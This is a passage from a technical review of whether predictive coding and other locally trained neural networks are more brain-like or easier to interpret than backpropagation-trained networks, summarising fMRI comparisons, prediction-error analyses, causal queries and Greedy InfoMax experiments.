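| Nayebi and colleagues | No | Yes | For some pairs of methods | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes | Mostly, in training | Yes | No |

The comparison of learning speed by Oliviers and colleagues is a good model for most of these conditions. They gave backpropagation and predictive coding the same initial weights and the same batches of data, repeated the experiment with different seeds, and chose the best learning rate for each method. They compared errors rather than representations, but other researchers could apply CKA to pairs of networks trained this way and compare the differences with the variation between seeds.

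Oliviers and colleagues also used both methods to train networks that compress MNIST images into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. Repeating the topology study on these networks would be useful because both would have to reconstruct their input. If the PCNs still merged separate pieces later, reconstruction couldn't be the only reason.

Using the same layers doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule if the training differs in other ways. For example, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), which compares networks with brain recordings, uses the same convolutional layers for each rule. But its backpropagation network is trained end to end to classify images, while its PCN learns from local prediction errors and has a separately trained classifier on top. Any difference between their representations could come from the learning rule or from the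 objective.

The comparison should also include untrained networks, because some measures barely distinguish a trained network from a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for sparse dictionary learning, to extract features from language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and from copies of those models with random weights.

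For each sampled feature, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature. Using only this description, the same model then judged whether highlighted words in other examples activated the feature. In many cases, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, with only a few concepts present at a time, and that random networks preserve this structure or even add to it.

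The scores were somewhat informative. They fell almost to chance in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and in the smaller models they were lower for random networks than for trained ones. Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

If a PCN and a backpropagation network got the same score on such a test, their features could be equally easy to describe, or the test might be unable to detect what either network has learned. Testing an untrained network as well would help to tell these explanations apart.

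A comparison with untrained networks would also help interpret the topology study. If untrained networks keep the nine discs apart through most of their layers, backpropagation must make the discs merge in earlier layers, and training may have changed the PCNs less. If the discs already merge early in untrained networks, training a PCN must prevent that.

Hardly anyone has run tests that meet all these conditions. As recently as April 2026, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) described direct comparisons of learning rules on identical architectures as rare. Interpretability research on PCNs has barely started. *Exploring the Inner Workings and Internal Representations of Predictive Coding Networks* (Satary Dizaji, 2025), a poster from October 2025, proposed using several interpretability methods to compare PCNs with feedforward networks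 on simple vision tasks, and described the internal representations of PCNs as still unknown. Satary Dizaji had no specific hypothesis, only a general belief that these representations would probably be more like the brain's. The project had some preliminary results, but no full results seem to have appeared since.

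## Are locally trained networks more like the visual cortex?

Researchers can test Satary Dizaji's guess that PCNs are more brain-like by showing the same pictures to networks and to people in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. RSA then compares a network's responses with those of a visual area.

Brain recordings provide a common reference for comparing both kinds of network. Measuring CKA between a PCN and a backpropagation network can show that they differ, but not which is more like the cortex. The cortex probably learns from local signals, so if the learning rule shapes representations, locally trained networks might resemble it more.

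But a higher similarity score wouldn't mean that a network is easier to interpret. Each fMRI voxel combines the activity of a huge number of neurons, so fMRI can't show whether a single neuron responds to one thing or to several. Like CKA, RSA can also fail to detect a rotation that mixes the neurons' responses. And neuroscientists only partly understand the visual cortex itself.

### Six versions of one network

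In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) built six versions of a video network they call a Predictive Brain Network (PBN). A PBN is a stack of autoencoders. At each level, an encoder compresses the input, and a decoder uses the compressed version to predict what that level will receive next. The level above takes the compressed version as its input. Each prediction also feeds back into the encoder at the next time step, so earlier frames affect how the network processes later ones.

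The networks learned from short, unlabeled clips of natural video. Most versions use a contrastive loss, which is low when a prediction is close to the actual next input and far from other inputs.

| Version | Loss at every level | Gradients blocked between levels | Subtracts predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | No training | No |
| Backprop | No, contrastive at the top only | No | No |
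| Backprop + local loss | Contrastive | No | No |
| Local gradients | Contrastive | Yes | No |
| Local gradients + subtract | Contrastive | Yes | Yes |
| Classic PC | Squared error | Yes | Yes |

(At the lowest level, all the trained versions learn to reconstruct pixels.)

"Local" here means block-local training, with one block per level. Each convolutional stage of the encoder has at least three groups of layers. Gütlin and colleagues defend this by saying they rule out exact gradients passed through thousands of operations in the brain, but not shallow backpropagation. They also acknowledge that the contrastive loss makes learning non-local in time, because it compares a prediction with inputs from other moments. A brain would have to keep those inputs in memory.

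A PBN also isn't a PCN in the sense used so far, since its activities don't settle to minimise an energy. The experiment therefore mainly tests the effect of blocking gradients between levels. The cleanest comparison is between "backprop + local loss" and "local gradients", which differ only in whether those gradients are blocked.

### Similarity to human visual areas

Gütlin and colleagues compared the networks with fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset to 515 photographs that all eight participants had seen. For each of seven regions of the visual cortex, they used other photographs to adjust the weight given to each network feature, then measured how similar the network was to the fMRI responses on the 515.

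They also tested two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, which gives 14 comparisons for each version of the PBN. The table shows how many of the differences were statistically significant.

| PBN versions | Comparisons | PBN more similar to cortex | Standard network more similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Backprop, and backprop + local loss | 28 | 16 | 2 |
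| Both versions with subtraction | 28 | 2 | 21 |

The version with blocked gradients beat the standard networks in 50% of its comparisons, and the two versions with free gradients did so in 57% of theirs. Counting wins compares the versions only indirectly, but the results don't suggest that blocking gradients makes a network more like the cortex. They do suggest that blocking gradients does little to reduce the resemblance.

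The PBNs' wins over the standard networks can't be attributed to the learning rule alone, because ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt learned to classify labelled photographs, while the PBNs learned to predict unlabelled video. All five trained PBNs also beat PredNet, an older network inspired by predictive coding, in every region. PredNet was about the same size and learned from the same videos, but it also learns by end-to-end backpropagation, so its worse results aren't evidence against local learning. The untrained PBN did not differ significantly from PredNet in any region.

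Similarity to cortex wasn't closely related to task performance. Gütlin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise actions from the activities of each network's last encoder layer. On UCF-101, a set of clips showing 101 kinds of action, a linear classifier scored 46% and 34% with the two standard networks, around 30% with the three trained PBNs that don't subtract predictions, and under 10% with PredNet. On Moments in Time, a harder set, the standard networks scored 10% and 6%, and the same three PBNs scored about 4%.

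The gap was smaller with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each clip the label of the most similar known clip. On UCF-101, the standard networks scored 88% and 92% with this classifier, and the three PBNs scored 82% to 85%.

### What the decoders add

A standard image classifier has no top-down predictions, so Gütlin and colleagues asked whether the PBN's decoders explain anything about brain responses that its encoders don't. They measured how much of the variation in the responses the encoders and decoders explain together, then subtracted what the encoders explain alone. For example, if the encoders explain 30% and the two together explain 34%, the decoders add 4 percentage points.

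Extra predictors usually improve a fit, so the untrained network is an important control. Every version with a contrastive loss beat it in all seven regions, which means that the decoders had learned something relevant. The decoders also improved the fit more in the "local gradients" version than in the "backprop" version in three regions (early, midparietal and ventral), and in no region significantly less.

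Gütlin and colleagues take this as a sign that stricter predictive coding puts more unique information into the predictions. That is possible, but the "backprop" version has no contrastive loss at its lower levels, so the difference could come from the extra losses rather than the blocked gradients. The encoders could also have got worse. If blocking gradients reduced the encoders' share from 30% to 28% and the total stayed at 34%, the decoders' contribution would rise from 4 points to 6 even though the decoders had learned nothing new.

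They also reproduced a result from a 2017 experiment by Schwiedrzik and Freiwald, in which macaques learned which face would follow which. The experimenters then changed the first face of a pair, so that the second had an unexpected identity or viewing angle. In an area that mainly distinguishes viewing angles, the error for an unexpected angle soon faded, but the error for an unexpected identity lasted. This suggests that predictions about identity were reaching the area from higher in the visual hierarchy.

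The "local gradients" PBN showed the same pattern in its first two levels after training on similar pairs of faces. This supports the idea that top-down predictions affect lower levels in the network much as they do in the monkeys. Gütlin and colleagues ran this test only on the "local gradients" version, so the result can't show whether blocking the gradients matters.

### The cost of subtracting predictions

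Two of the PBN versions pass only prediction errors upward, as in classic predictive coding. Both were fairly similar to early visual cortex but much less similar to higher areas.

"Local gradients + subtract" differs from "local gradients" only in the subtraction, so the subtraction itself seems to cause the harm. Gütlin and colleagues explain that it removes whatever the network can already predict, leaving higher levels little to build on. In the brain, by contrast, highly predictable pictures still produce strong responses throughout the visual areas. The researchers suggest that predictions may instead scale or gate the incoming signal.

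This is a problem for the classic theory, but it may not apply in the same way to every network that sends errors forward. In Rao and Ballard's model, the higher level already holds an estimate of the input, and the error only corrects that estimate while the network settles.

The "classic PC" version also replaces the contrastive loss with squared error. None of the six versions uses squared error at every level without subtraction, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from the loss. Judging by their titles, two other papers from the group are more favorable to predictive coding: *Predictive Coding algorithms induce brain-like responses in Artificial Neural Networks* (Gütlin and Auksztulewicz, 2025) and *Predictive coding networks capture human neural representations missing in supervised DNNs* (Gütlin, Kittelmann and Auksztulewicz, 2026). Gütlin and colleagues cite both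 for the possibility that purely predictive losses produce more brain-like representations, but say that their PBN results don't support scaling this approach up.

### A V1 result that depended on the analysis

Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher in Switzerland, compared predictive coding with backpropagation more directly in a series of 2026 studies. He trained a small convolutional network with each method on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using five random seeds, and kept an untrained copy as a baseline. He then compared the networks with the fMRI responses of three people to 720 pictures of objects. His conclusions changed several times, mostly because of his own follow-up checks.

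A coding error distorted the first results in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, which seemed to show that training with predictive coding preserves much of an untrained network's similarity to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, while backpropagation destroys most of it. The error was in batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its mean and variance. The predictive coding networks recalculated these values for every batch of test images instead of using those stored during training, which removed the drift that the study was meant to measure.

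With the mistake repaired, similarity to V1 fell by 0.040 during training with predictive coding and by 0.031 with backpropagation. The apparent advantage of local learning had gone. (All the scores are low, partly because the recordings are noisy. In V1, one person's responses match the average of the other two with a score of only 0.051.)

In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) then found that the size of the test images affected the results. The networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide, but he had tested them at 224 pixels. When tested at 32 pixels, networks trained with backpropagation ended with the same similarity to V1 as they started with, while those trained with predictive coding still lost 0.025.

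That loss is weak evidence about predictive coding, because the networks' weights hardly changed. In the run Leutenegger measured, predictive coding changed the first layer's weights by 2.1% of their initial size, compared with 29.4% for backpropagation, and didn't update the third layer at all. The predictive coding network was close to a random network with a trained classifier on top, and it classified only 56.7% of test images correctly, compared with 75.0% for backpropagation (one run each). Leutenegger suspects that the stored normalisation values caused the loss, but he hasn't tested this directly.

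Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, traced the untrained network's lead over backpropagation to how he had prepared the brain data. RSA often uses correlations to measure how different two patterns are, and a response that every picture produces can dominate these correlations. Suppose two pictures change the activity of three voxels by (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). These patterns are exact opposites, so their correlation is −1. If every picture also produces a response of (10, 20, 30), the recorded patterns are (11, 19, 30) and (9, 21, 30), and their correlation is about 0.99.

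When the shared response is left in, the differences between pictures mostly reflect how strongly each picture drives that response. The untrained network's activities have a similar structure, more so than the backpropagation network's, and this gave the untrained network its lead of 0.030. Removing the shared response reduced the lead to 0.005.

Leutenegger then predicted that the same lead would appear in the Natural Scenes Dataset if he left the shared response in, and it did. With the unprocessed data, the untrained network led by 0.116 on average and was ahead for all eight people. With the standard processing, it was behind by 0.012.

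He also ran 28 versions of the RSA on the original data. Five favoured the untrained network, nine favoured backpropagation and 14 showed no clear difference between the two, so a researcher who ran only one version could have reported any of these three results.

Each voxel's response can also be predicted from the network's activities using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. The regression fits each voxel's average separately, so the shared response doesn't affect it. Networks trained with backpropagation predicted the responses better than the untrained network in both datasets, and better than predictive coding networks for all five seeds in the original data. This isn't strong evidence against predictive coding, because the predictive coding networks had learned so little, but the original claim that predictive coding preserves V1-like structure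 is no longer supported.

Even a good score in V1 may not mean much, because in both datasets a simple description of brightness and contrast across the picture predicted V1 better than any of the networks did. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, its predictions had a typical correlation of 0.417 with the responses, compared with 0.395 for backpropagation and 0.342 for the untrained network.

Effects of learning are more likely to appear in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), which responds to objects. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, the networks trained with backpropagation and predictive coding both aligned better with LOC than the untrained network did, with no significant difference between the two. But Leutenegger compared LOC with the third layer, whose weights predictive coding never changed. The predictive coding network's advantage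 over the untrained network must therefore come from something else, such as the small changes in the earlier layers or the normalisation.

The PBN study needs some of the same checks, because it also uses correlations to measure how different two patterns are. Its untrained network did poorly, so a shared response doesn't seem to have inflated that network's score in the same way. A brightness-and-contrast baseline would be particularly useful for early visual cortex, where even the versions with subtraction did well.

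## Do prediction errors and top-down predictions make a network easier to read?

Unlike a feedforward network, a PCN has a prediction error for every unit and an energy for every layer. In a generative PCN, the predictions also run down to the input, where a researcher can display them as images. How much the errors, energies and predictions help with interpretation depends largely on which way the predictions run, because an error in a network that predicts labels measures something different from an error in a network that predicts images.

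### Errors in a network that predicts labels

Neuroscientists often describe prediction errors as signals of surprise. If that were right, a map of a network's errors would show which parts of an image were unexpected. Rosenbaum tested this on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network with about 144 million weights, already trained on ImageNet by backpropagation. He gave it a photograph, fixed the output to a label and calculated the errors in layers 1 and 10. He then combined the errors at each position into a single size to make a map he could compare with the photograph.

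The first two photographs showed a triceratops and an Irish wolfhound, and the label for each was the network's own top guess. The prediction errors weren't zero, even though nothing about these pairs should be surprising. They were largest on the animal, which is the most predictable part of the picture once the label is known.

For another photograph, the network gave "carousel" a probability of 0.9991 and "bald eagle" a probability of less than one in ten million. When Rosenbaum used "bald eagle" as the label, the errors were much larger overall, and larger in places that matter for that label, such as the bird's white head.

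The overall size of the errors therefore reflected the mismatch, but their location didn't show what was unexpected. The cross-entropy loss explains the size, because it makes the output error for the labelled class 1 minus its probability, which is 0.0009 for "carousel" and almost exactly 1 for "bald eagle".

A hidden unit's settled error, like the gradient of the loss, depends on how strongly the unit affects the output. Suppose the two-weight network from earlier has a second hidden unit with no effect on the output, and an odd input drives this unit to 10, far outside its usual range. When the network settles, the first hidden unit still has an error of 0.4. The second stays at 10 and has an error of zero, although only its activity is unusual.

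Rosenbaum looked at only a few images, and he cautions that weights trained by predictive coding might give different results. But the link between a unit's error and its effect on the output holds for any weights. He also found that strict predictive coding and the fixed prediction assumption gave similar maps.

This makes the errors of a discriminative PCN less useful than they sound. One backward pass already gives a map of the gradient for any network trained by backpropagation. The errors also vanish when the output isn't clamped, even if the input is pure noise.

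### Errors in a network that predicts images

In a generative PCN, the errors at the lowest layer are the actual pixels minus the predicted ones, so they measure how poorly the network fits the input, and no label is needed. For example, suppose one hidden unit predicts three pixels, each with a weight of 1. If the pixels are (1, 1, 1), the unit settles at 1 and there are no errors. If they are (1, 1, 4), it settles at 2, and the errors are −1, −1 and 2. The third pixel has the largest error, but the other two also have errors because the hidden unit has moved to fit all three.

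A large prediction error is surprising only if the model assigns it a small variance. An error of 2 is one standard deviation if the variance is 4, but ten if the variance is 0.04. An error map can therefore mislead anyone who ignores the precisions (inverse variances).

*Single State Update Predictive Coding training for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) applies the same idea over time. It uses predictive coding to forecast the next image in a sequence and measures the squared difference between the forecast and the actual image when something abnormal happens. In one test, a moving digit turns into a different digit but keeps moving in the same direction.

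This is closer to the everyday sense of surprise, but it doesn't depend on local learning, since a network trained by backpropagation to forecast images has the same kind of error at its output. A generative PCN also has errors at its hidden layers, which measure how badly one layer's activity fits the prediction from the layer above. These are harder to use because an inspector has to know what the hidden units represent to interpret them.

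### Energy as a warning sign

The energy is the sum of all the squared errors, so it might indicate whether an input is unlike the training data. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) tested this on a PCN trained to classify MNIST digits, comparing its energy on MNIST with its energy on four unfamiliar datasets, including letters and pictures of clothing. The energy separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the classifier's output probabilities did.

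*Spiking Graph Predictive Coding for Reliable OOD Generalization* (2026) reports that prediction errors were larger when confidence was lower on three standard datasets. This correlation is weak evidence, because it would also appear if the errors only duplicated the information in the confidence. Better evidence is that the method gave more reliable uncertainty estimates than two alternatives when the test data differed from the training data. Gütlin and colleagues also report that their PBNs support uncertainty estimation.

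Low energy doesn't guarantee that an input resembles the training data. Oliviers and colleagues mapped the energy of small PCNs trained on XOR, where each input is a pair of numbers, each −1 or 1, and the correct output is 1 if the numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. The discriminative PCN had low energy across broad regions, some of them far from any training example. The generative PCN had its lowest energy at the average of each class. In XOR both classes average to (0, 0), which isn't one of the four training inputs.

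They then searched for low-energy images of digits by fixing a label, starting from random pixels and changing the image until its energy was as low as that of the lowest 10% of real test images. Even when the image had to satisfy both a discriminative and a generative PCN, the results often had noisy backgrounds and badly formed digits. A bidirectional PCN, in which the two sets of predictions share the same hidden layers, produced much more realistic digits. The bidirectional network's energy was low only near real examples, because each set of predictions ruled out some of the other's mistakes.

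These findings are compatible with the benchmark results because Oliviers and colleagues deliberately searched for low-energy inputs, whereas nobody chose the letters and clothing for their low energy. Energy may therefore help detect inputs that happen to be unfamiliar, but it's a poor defence against inputs optimised to look normal.

Settling moves energy between layers, so the layer with the most energy may not be the one where something went wrong. In the two-weight example, all of the initial energy of 0.5 is at the output. After settling, 0.08 is in the hidden layer and 0.02 is at the output, so the hidden layer has four-fifths of the remaining energy even though the mismatch began at the output.

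### What generative PCNs represent

The most direct way to read a generative PCN is to display its predictions. *Local minimization of prediction errors drives learning of invariant object representations* (Brucklacher, Bohté and colleagues, 2023) compares what the layers of such a network encode with the images those layers produce.

The network had three layers above the input and was trained on six-frame sequences of an object moving, rotating or changing size. The objects were ten handwritten digits or five toys. The learning rule was local and used no labels. Within a sequence, the network kept its activity between frames, so it started each new frame with its representation of the previous one.

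The researchers then trained a linear classifier on two-thirds of the frames to identify the object from the 30 top-layer units, and tested it on the rest.

| Images | Network trained on sequences | Network trained on separate frames | Classifier on the raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating toys | 95.8% | 18.3% | 83.3% |
| Digits moving in large steps | 94.6% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Digits changing size | 91.7% | 75.8% | 100.0% |

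The top layer had learned to represent which object was present, largely regardless of its position or angle. The network trained on separate frames used the same local rule but reset its activity after each frame, and did much worse. Local learning therefore produced these representations only when the network was shown related images in succession and carried its activity over between them.

The test frames showed objects from the training sequences, so this was a fairly easy test of generalisation. With up to 200 training sequences, accuracy on digits the network had never seen was above 60%, or above 75% in a larger network.

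Brucklacher and colleagues tested what each layer could reproduce by showing the network an image, letting it settle, removing the image and sending one layer's activity back down as predictions. Images from the first layer above the input closely resembled the originals, while those from higher layers were blurry or showed the object at the wrong position, angle or size.

This follows from what the top layer had learned. Each pattern of activity in that layer produces only one prediction, so if the layer represents a "0" the same way wherever it appears, the prediction can't always put the "0" in the right place. The more a layer ignores the details of a particular view, the less its prediction looks like the input image.

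The generative PCNs trained by Oliviers and colleagues had a similar limitation. Given only a label, they produced something close to the average image of the class. That image is easy to recognise, but it doesn't show which features the network uses to distinguish classes.

Choksi, Zalaffi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Analysing the impact of brain-inspired predictive coding dynamics* that reconstructed pixels don't reveal the information that distinguishes one class from another, so they used class activation maps instead. Their network was VGG16, an image classifier, with added feedback connections that update its activities in a way inspired by predictive coding. They scored from 0 to 1 how well the maps overlapped with outlines of the objects in 2,000 photographs.

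The overlap began at about 0.30, rose by at most about 0.01 as the activities were updated, and then fell. Feedback helped more when the images were very noisy. These effects are small and preliminary, and Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that such maps have limitations.

### Fixing a unit and letting the rest settle

Researchers can test what a unit in a feedforward network does by activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy the unit's activity from one run into the other, and continue the forward pass. Only the later layers can change, so any difference in the output comes from the patched unit.

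A PCN also allows internal conditioning, in which a researcher fixes a hidden unit at a chosen value and lets all the other free activities settle. This can change earlier layers as well as later ones. Unlike activation patching, it shows what else the network would infer if that unit's value were an observation.

*Predictive Coding beyond Correlations* (Salvatori, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) shows how to ask either what an observation implies or what an intervention would do. In its example, education and income both depend on intelligence. Learning that someone has a lot of education is evidence that they are intelligent, so it raises their expected income by more than the effect of the education itself. Giving a randomly chosen person more education raises their expected income only through that effect.

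Suppose intelligence is 0 on average, education equals intelligence plus noise, and income equals intelligence plus education plus noise, with every variance equal to 1. A researcher can answer a conditional query by fixing education at 2 and letting the PCN settle, which moves intelligence to 1 and income to 3. To simulate an intervention instead, the researcher fixes education at 2 and also holds its prediction error at zero. Education can then no longer affect the estimate of intelligence, which stays at 0, and income settles at 2.

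To intervene on a variable in causal inference, a researcher normally has to cut the connections leading into it. Salvatori and colleagues prove that holding the variable's prediction error at zero has the same effect in any PCN whose connections form no loops. In a discriminative PCN with a free output, this intervention is equivalent to activation patching, because the earlier layers keep their feedforward values.

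A PCN therefore mainly adds conditional queries, which let a researcher fix a unit in a high layer and see what activity in lower layers would go with it. Shaw and colleagues describe this as approximate inversion. But many inputs can produce the same activity in a discriminative PCN, so the result is only one possibility. Researchers can also use gradients from backpropagation to search for inputs that produce a given activity in an ordinary network, so the advantage of a PCN is partly convenience.

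Salvatori and colleagues also use PCNs to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The network first infers the unobserved factors from what actually happened, then holds them fixed while the researcher changes one variable. For instance, if income equals education plus other factors, a person with an education of 1 and an income of 3 must have other factors worth 2. With an education of 2, their income would have been 4.

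In tests on artificial data, the PCNs accurately estimated the answers to all three kinds of query, given the correct causal graph and the assumption that no hidden variable affected two observed ones. In a harder test, they predicted how a handwritten digit would have looked at a different angle. Their mean squared error was 0.0008, compared with 0.001 for an earlier method. The network could also handle a 40-degree rotation that was not in its training data, though with some noise.

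They also trained PCNs to learn which groups of units should be connected. In one experiment, the network received two digits, but only the first determined the label. It soon removed the connections from the second digit. It first used a direct connection from the first digit to the label, then replaced it with a path through a hidden layer. A researcher can read this structure easily, but only because the groups at either end have known meanings.

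The same applies to the causal queries, where "education" and "rotation angle" had names before training began. If a researcher doesn't know what two hidden units represent, fixing one at 3 and finding that the other settles at 5 explains very little, even though the query worked.

### World models without labels

This problem would be much larger in an AI built on the same principles as the brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes it in his 2022 series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He argues that most of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. The genome provides the learning algorithm and the broad wiring, but the content of a person's world model comes from experience. Such a model could have an enormous number of learned variables, none of them labeled with what they stand for.

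Byrnes points out that the brain also faces this problem. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem have to respond to things like danger or food, but the genome can't specify which neurons in the cortex will come to represent them. Part of his answer is that the brain trains predictors. If a pattern of cortical activity regularly comes just before a blow to the face, a predictor can learn to trigger a flinch when that pattern appears. The predictor works like a decoder trained with the innate reaction as its label.

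Predictive coding doesn't label what each unit represents. An engineer might know that a unit carries a prediction and which layer receives it, but not what the prediction is about. Near the input, the engineer can display the prediction as an image. In higher layers, the unit predicts the activity of other unlabelled units, and sending that prediction down to the input may give only a blurred average. Some variables, such as whether a speaker is joking, may have no typical image.

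Prediction errors don't always determine what individual units represent. In a linear generative PCN where every precision is 1, rotating a hidden layer's activities and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change any pixel prediction or the total energy. Minimizing this energy therefore doesn't favor units that each represent a single feature.

A network may be easier to read if its designers give some variables a meaning in advance by fixing them during training. Oliviers and colleagues did this with a bidirectional PCN trained on CIFAR-10. They held 10 of the 266 units in its top layer at the class label and left the other 256 free to represent whatever else helped to reconstruct the image. The MNIST version could reproduce 4s in different styles, so its free units had learned something about style. But the method works only for properties that someone has already labelled, and 96% of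 the top layer in the CIFAR-10 network remained unlabelled.

Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, are more hopeful than Byrnes. They argue that current language models already use a form of predictive coding, since they learn by predicting the next piece of text, but lack three things the brain has: actions tightly linked to predictions, a hierarchy of reusable parts, and a memory for particular events. They expect that adding these would make AI safer and easier to interpret.

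Rao and colleagues propose a world model in which each level breaks a problem into simpler pieces. For example, it could divide a building into rooms and rooms into corridors, or a handwritten 8 into loops and loops into strokes. The networks that predict the world would be separate from those that choose actions. In one version, a language model would receive summaries of the world model's state and describe them in words.

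A structure like this could help an inspector find the right part of the network to examine. For example, it would help to know that a group of units predicts what will happen and has no direct role in choosing actions. But the parts in these examples are easy to understand because people already have names for them, and a network that learned its own parts might divide the world differently. The language model would also have to learn to translate the world model's states, and its descriptions could be fluent but wrong.

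Rao and colleagues present their proposal in a perspective article and don't test whether it makes a network easier to interpret. Their case also depends more on the architecture than on local learning, since they suggest that each prediction network could be a transformer. If dividing a world model into clear parts did make it readable, engineers could try the same design with backpropagation.

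## Does training each layer on its own objective make a network easier to take apart?

In block-local training, each block has its own objective, so researchers know the training goal of every block, which they don't know for the hidden layers of a network trained end to end with a single loss at the output. This might let them study the blocks one at a time. Forward-forward training might allow the same for layers, since each layer has its own goodness score.

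But knowing an objective doesn't reveal the features that satisfy it. Language models are trained to predict the next word, and knowing this hasn't made them easy to interpret. A block that learns to recognise birds could use beaks, feathers or the sky behind them and reach the same loss. Later blocks also depend on earlier ones. A unit in the third block responds to patterns of activity in the second, so relating it to the image requires understanding the first two blocks.

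Sharkey and colleagues doubt that layers are natural units. Some representations in language models seem to span several layers, and experiments that edit single layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit. But these findings come from networks trained end to end. When gradients can't pass between blocks, an early block can't learn to do half of a computation for a later block to finish, so the boundaries between blocks might be more meaningful.

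### Greedy InfoMax

In *Putting An End to End-to-End*, Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) divided a deep network into modules and trained them without labels. Their method, Greedy InfoMax, is block-local training with each module as a block.

The objective relies on the fact that neighbouring pieces of data have a lot in common. Two adjacent patches of a photograph usually show the same object in the same light, and two nearby moments of speech usually come from the same speaker. Each module learns to tell a patch's true neighbour from patches chosen at random. If z is the module's representation of the patch, each candidate z′ gets the score

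f(z, z′) = exp(z′ᵀ W z)

where W is a learned table of weights. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true neighbour's share of the total score. If the true neighbour scores 6 and three random patches score 2, 1 and 1, its share is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. A module can reduce this loss by keeping information that neighbours share, but gains nothing from details found in only one patch.

This gives a rough idea of what each module contains, but not of which neurons contain it. To learn what individual neurons do, Löwe and colleagues had to look for the image patches that activated them most, as they would in any other network. Neurons in later modules seemed to respond to more abstract features, but this is based on a few examples.

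They also trained networks end to end with contrastive predictive coding, which uses the same kind of loss but only at the top. Despite its name, this method doesn't produce a PCN. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a linear classifier on the frozen network reached 81.9% accuracy with Greedy InfoMax and 80.5% with the end-to-end version. In speech networks, they trained a classifier on every layer to identify the speaker. Accuracy improved from layer to layer and was similar for both methods, but it was lower in the intermediate layers of a network trained end to end with labels. So the accuracy of speaker identification across layers depended more on the objective than on whether gradients could cross between modules.

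The result doesn't hold for every contrastive objective. *LoCo* (2020) applied the same scheme to SimCLR, a later method, and reported a significant loss in performance.

Löwe and colleagues also tried training the modules one at a time, freezing each before adding the next. The first module learned the same way as before, since the modules above can't affect it. The later ones overfitted more, and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.8%. What a later module learns therefore depends on the state of the modules below it during training, as well as on its own objective. A researcher can still finish studying the first module before adding the second, knowing that later modules won't change it.

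### Adding a constraint

Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas (2024), in *Smooth InfoMax*, added a constraint to Greedy InfoMax to make its modules easier to interpret. Instead of a fixed activity, each dimension of a module's output has a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i that depend on the input, and the module draws the activity at random from that distribution. The loss includes the penalty

½β Σ (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − log σ_i²)

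where β sets its strength. A dimension with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every input costs nothing, but it also carries no information. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the cost is 2.3 times β. Spreading the same information thinly over many dimensions generally costs more than concentrating it in one, so the penalty favours using few dimensions. The randomness also encourages nearby activities to represent similar inputs. When Denoodt and colleagues moved gradually from the representation of "bidi" to that of "baga" and decoded the steps in between, the sound changed smoothly.

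To measure how widely each module spreads its information, they took the representations of two sounds and replaced the first sound's values with the second's, but only in the dimensions where the two differed most. They then decoded the result and scored how far it still was from the second sound, from 0% for a perfect match to 100% if the replacement had no effect. The table gives this error after replacing 64 of the 512 dimensions. One dataset contains artificial syllables, and the other, LibriSpeech, contains real speech.

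| Module | Syllables, Greedy InfoMax | Syllables, Smooth InfoMax | LibriSpeech, Greedy InfoMax | LibriSpeech, Smooth InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 58% | 11% |
| 2 | 78% | 21% | 67% | 32% |
| 3 | 81% | 28% | 66% | 52% |

The improvement is large on the artificial data but much smaller in the third module on real speech, perhaps partly because Denoodt and colleagues used a weaker penalty there to protect accuracy.

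Even the weaker penalty reduced accuracy. A classifier on the finished network identified 96.0% of speakers instead of 98.6%, and 60.2% of speech sounds instead of 61.8%. Accuracy at identifying speakers fell further in the first module, from 88.3% to 68.4%. That module's information is more concentrated, perhaps partly because the module kept less of it.

Greedy InfoMax also blocks gradients but still spreads its information widely, so the improvement must come from the penalty and the random activities. Denoodt and colleagues say that end-to-end networks could use both as well. The experiment doesn't include a full comparison with such a network, so it can't show whether blocking the gradients helps.

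Having fewer dimensions to examine doesn't guarantee that each one has a clear meaning, either, since a single dimension could still mix the speaker's identity with the vowel. Denoodt and colleagues rely mainly on earlier research for the claim that this kind of penalty separates such properties.

### What greedy blocks discard

Both InfoMax methods train each module in a way that favors keeping information. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, tested what happens when each block is trained to classify images instead. They divided a 32-layer residual network into blocks, gave each block its own simple classifier and trained them on CIFAR-10. The error rate rose from 7.4% with end-to-end training to 10.3% with two blocks and 24.6% with sixteen.

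A linear classifier was much more accurate at classifying images from the activities of the early blocks than from those of the end-to-end network's early layers, but the later blocks added little to its accuracy.

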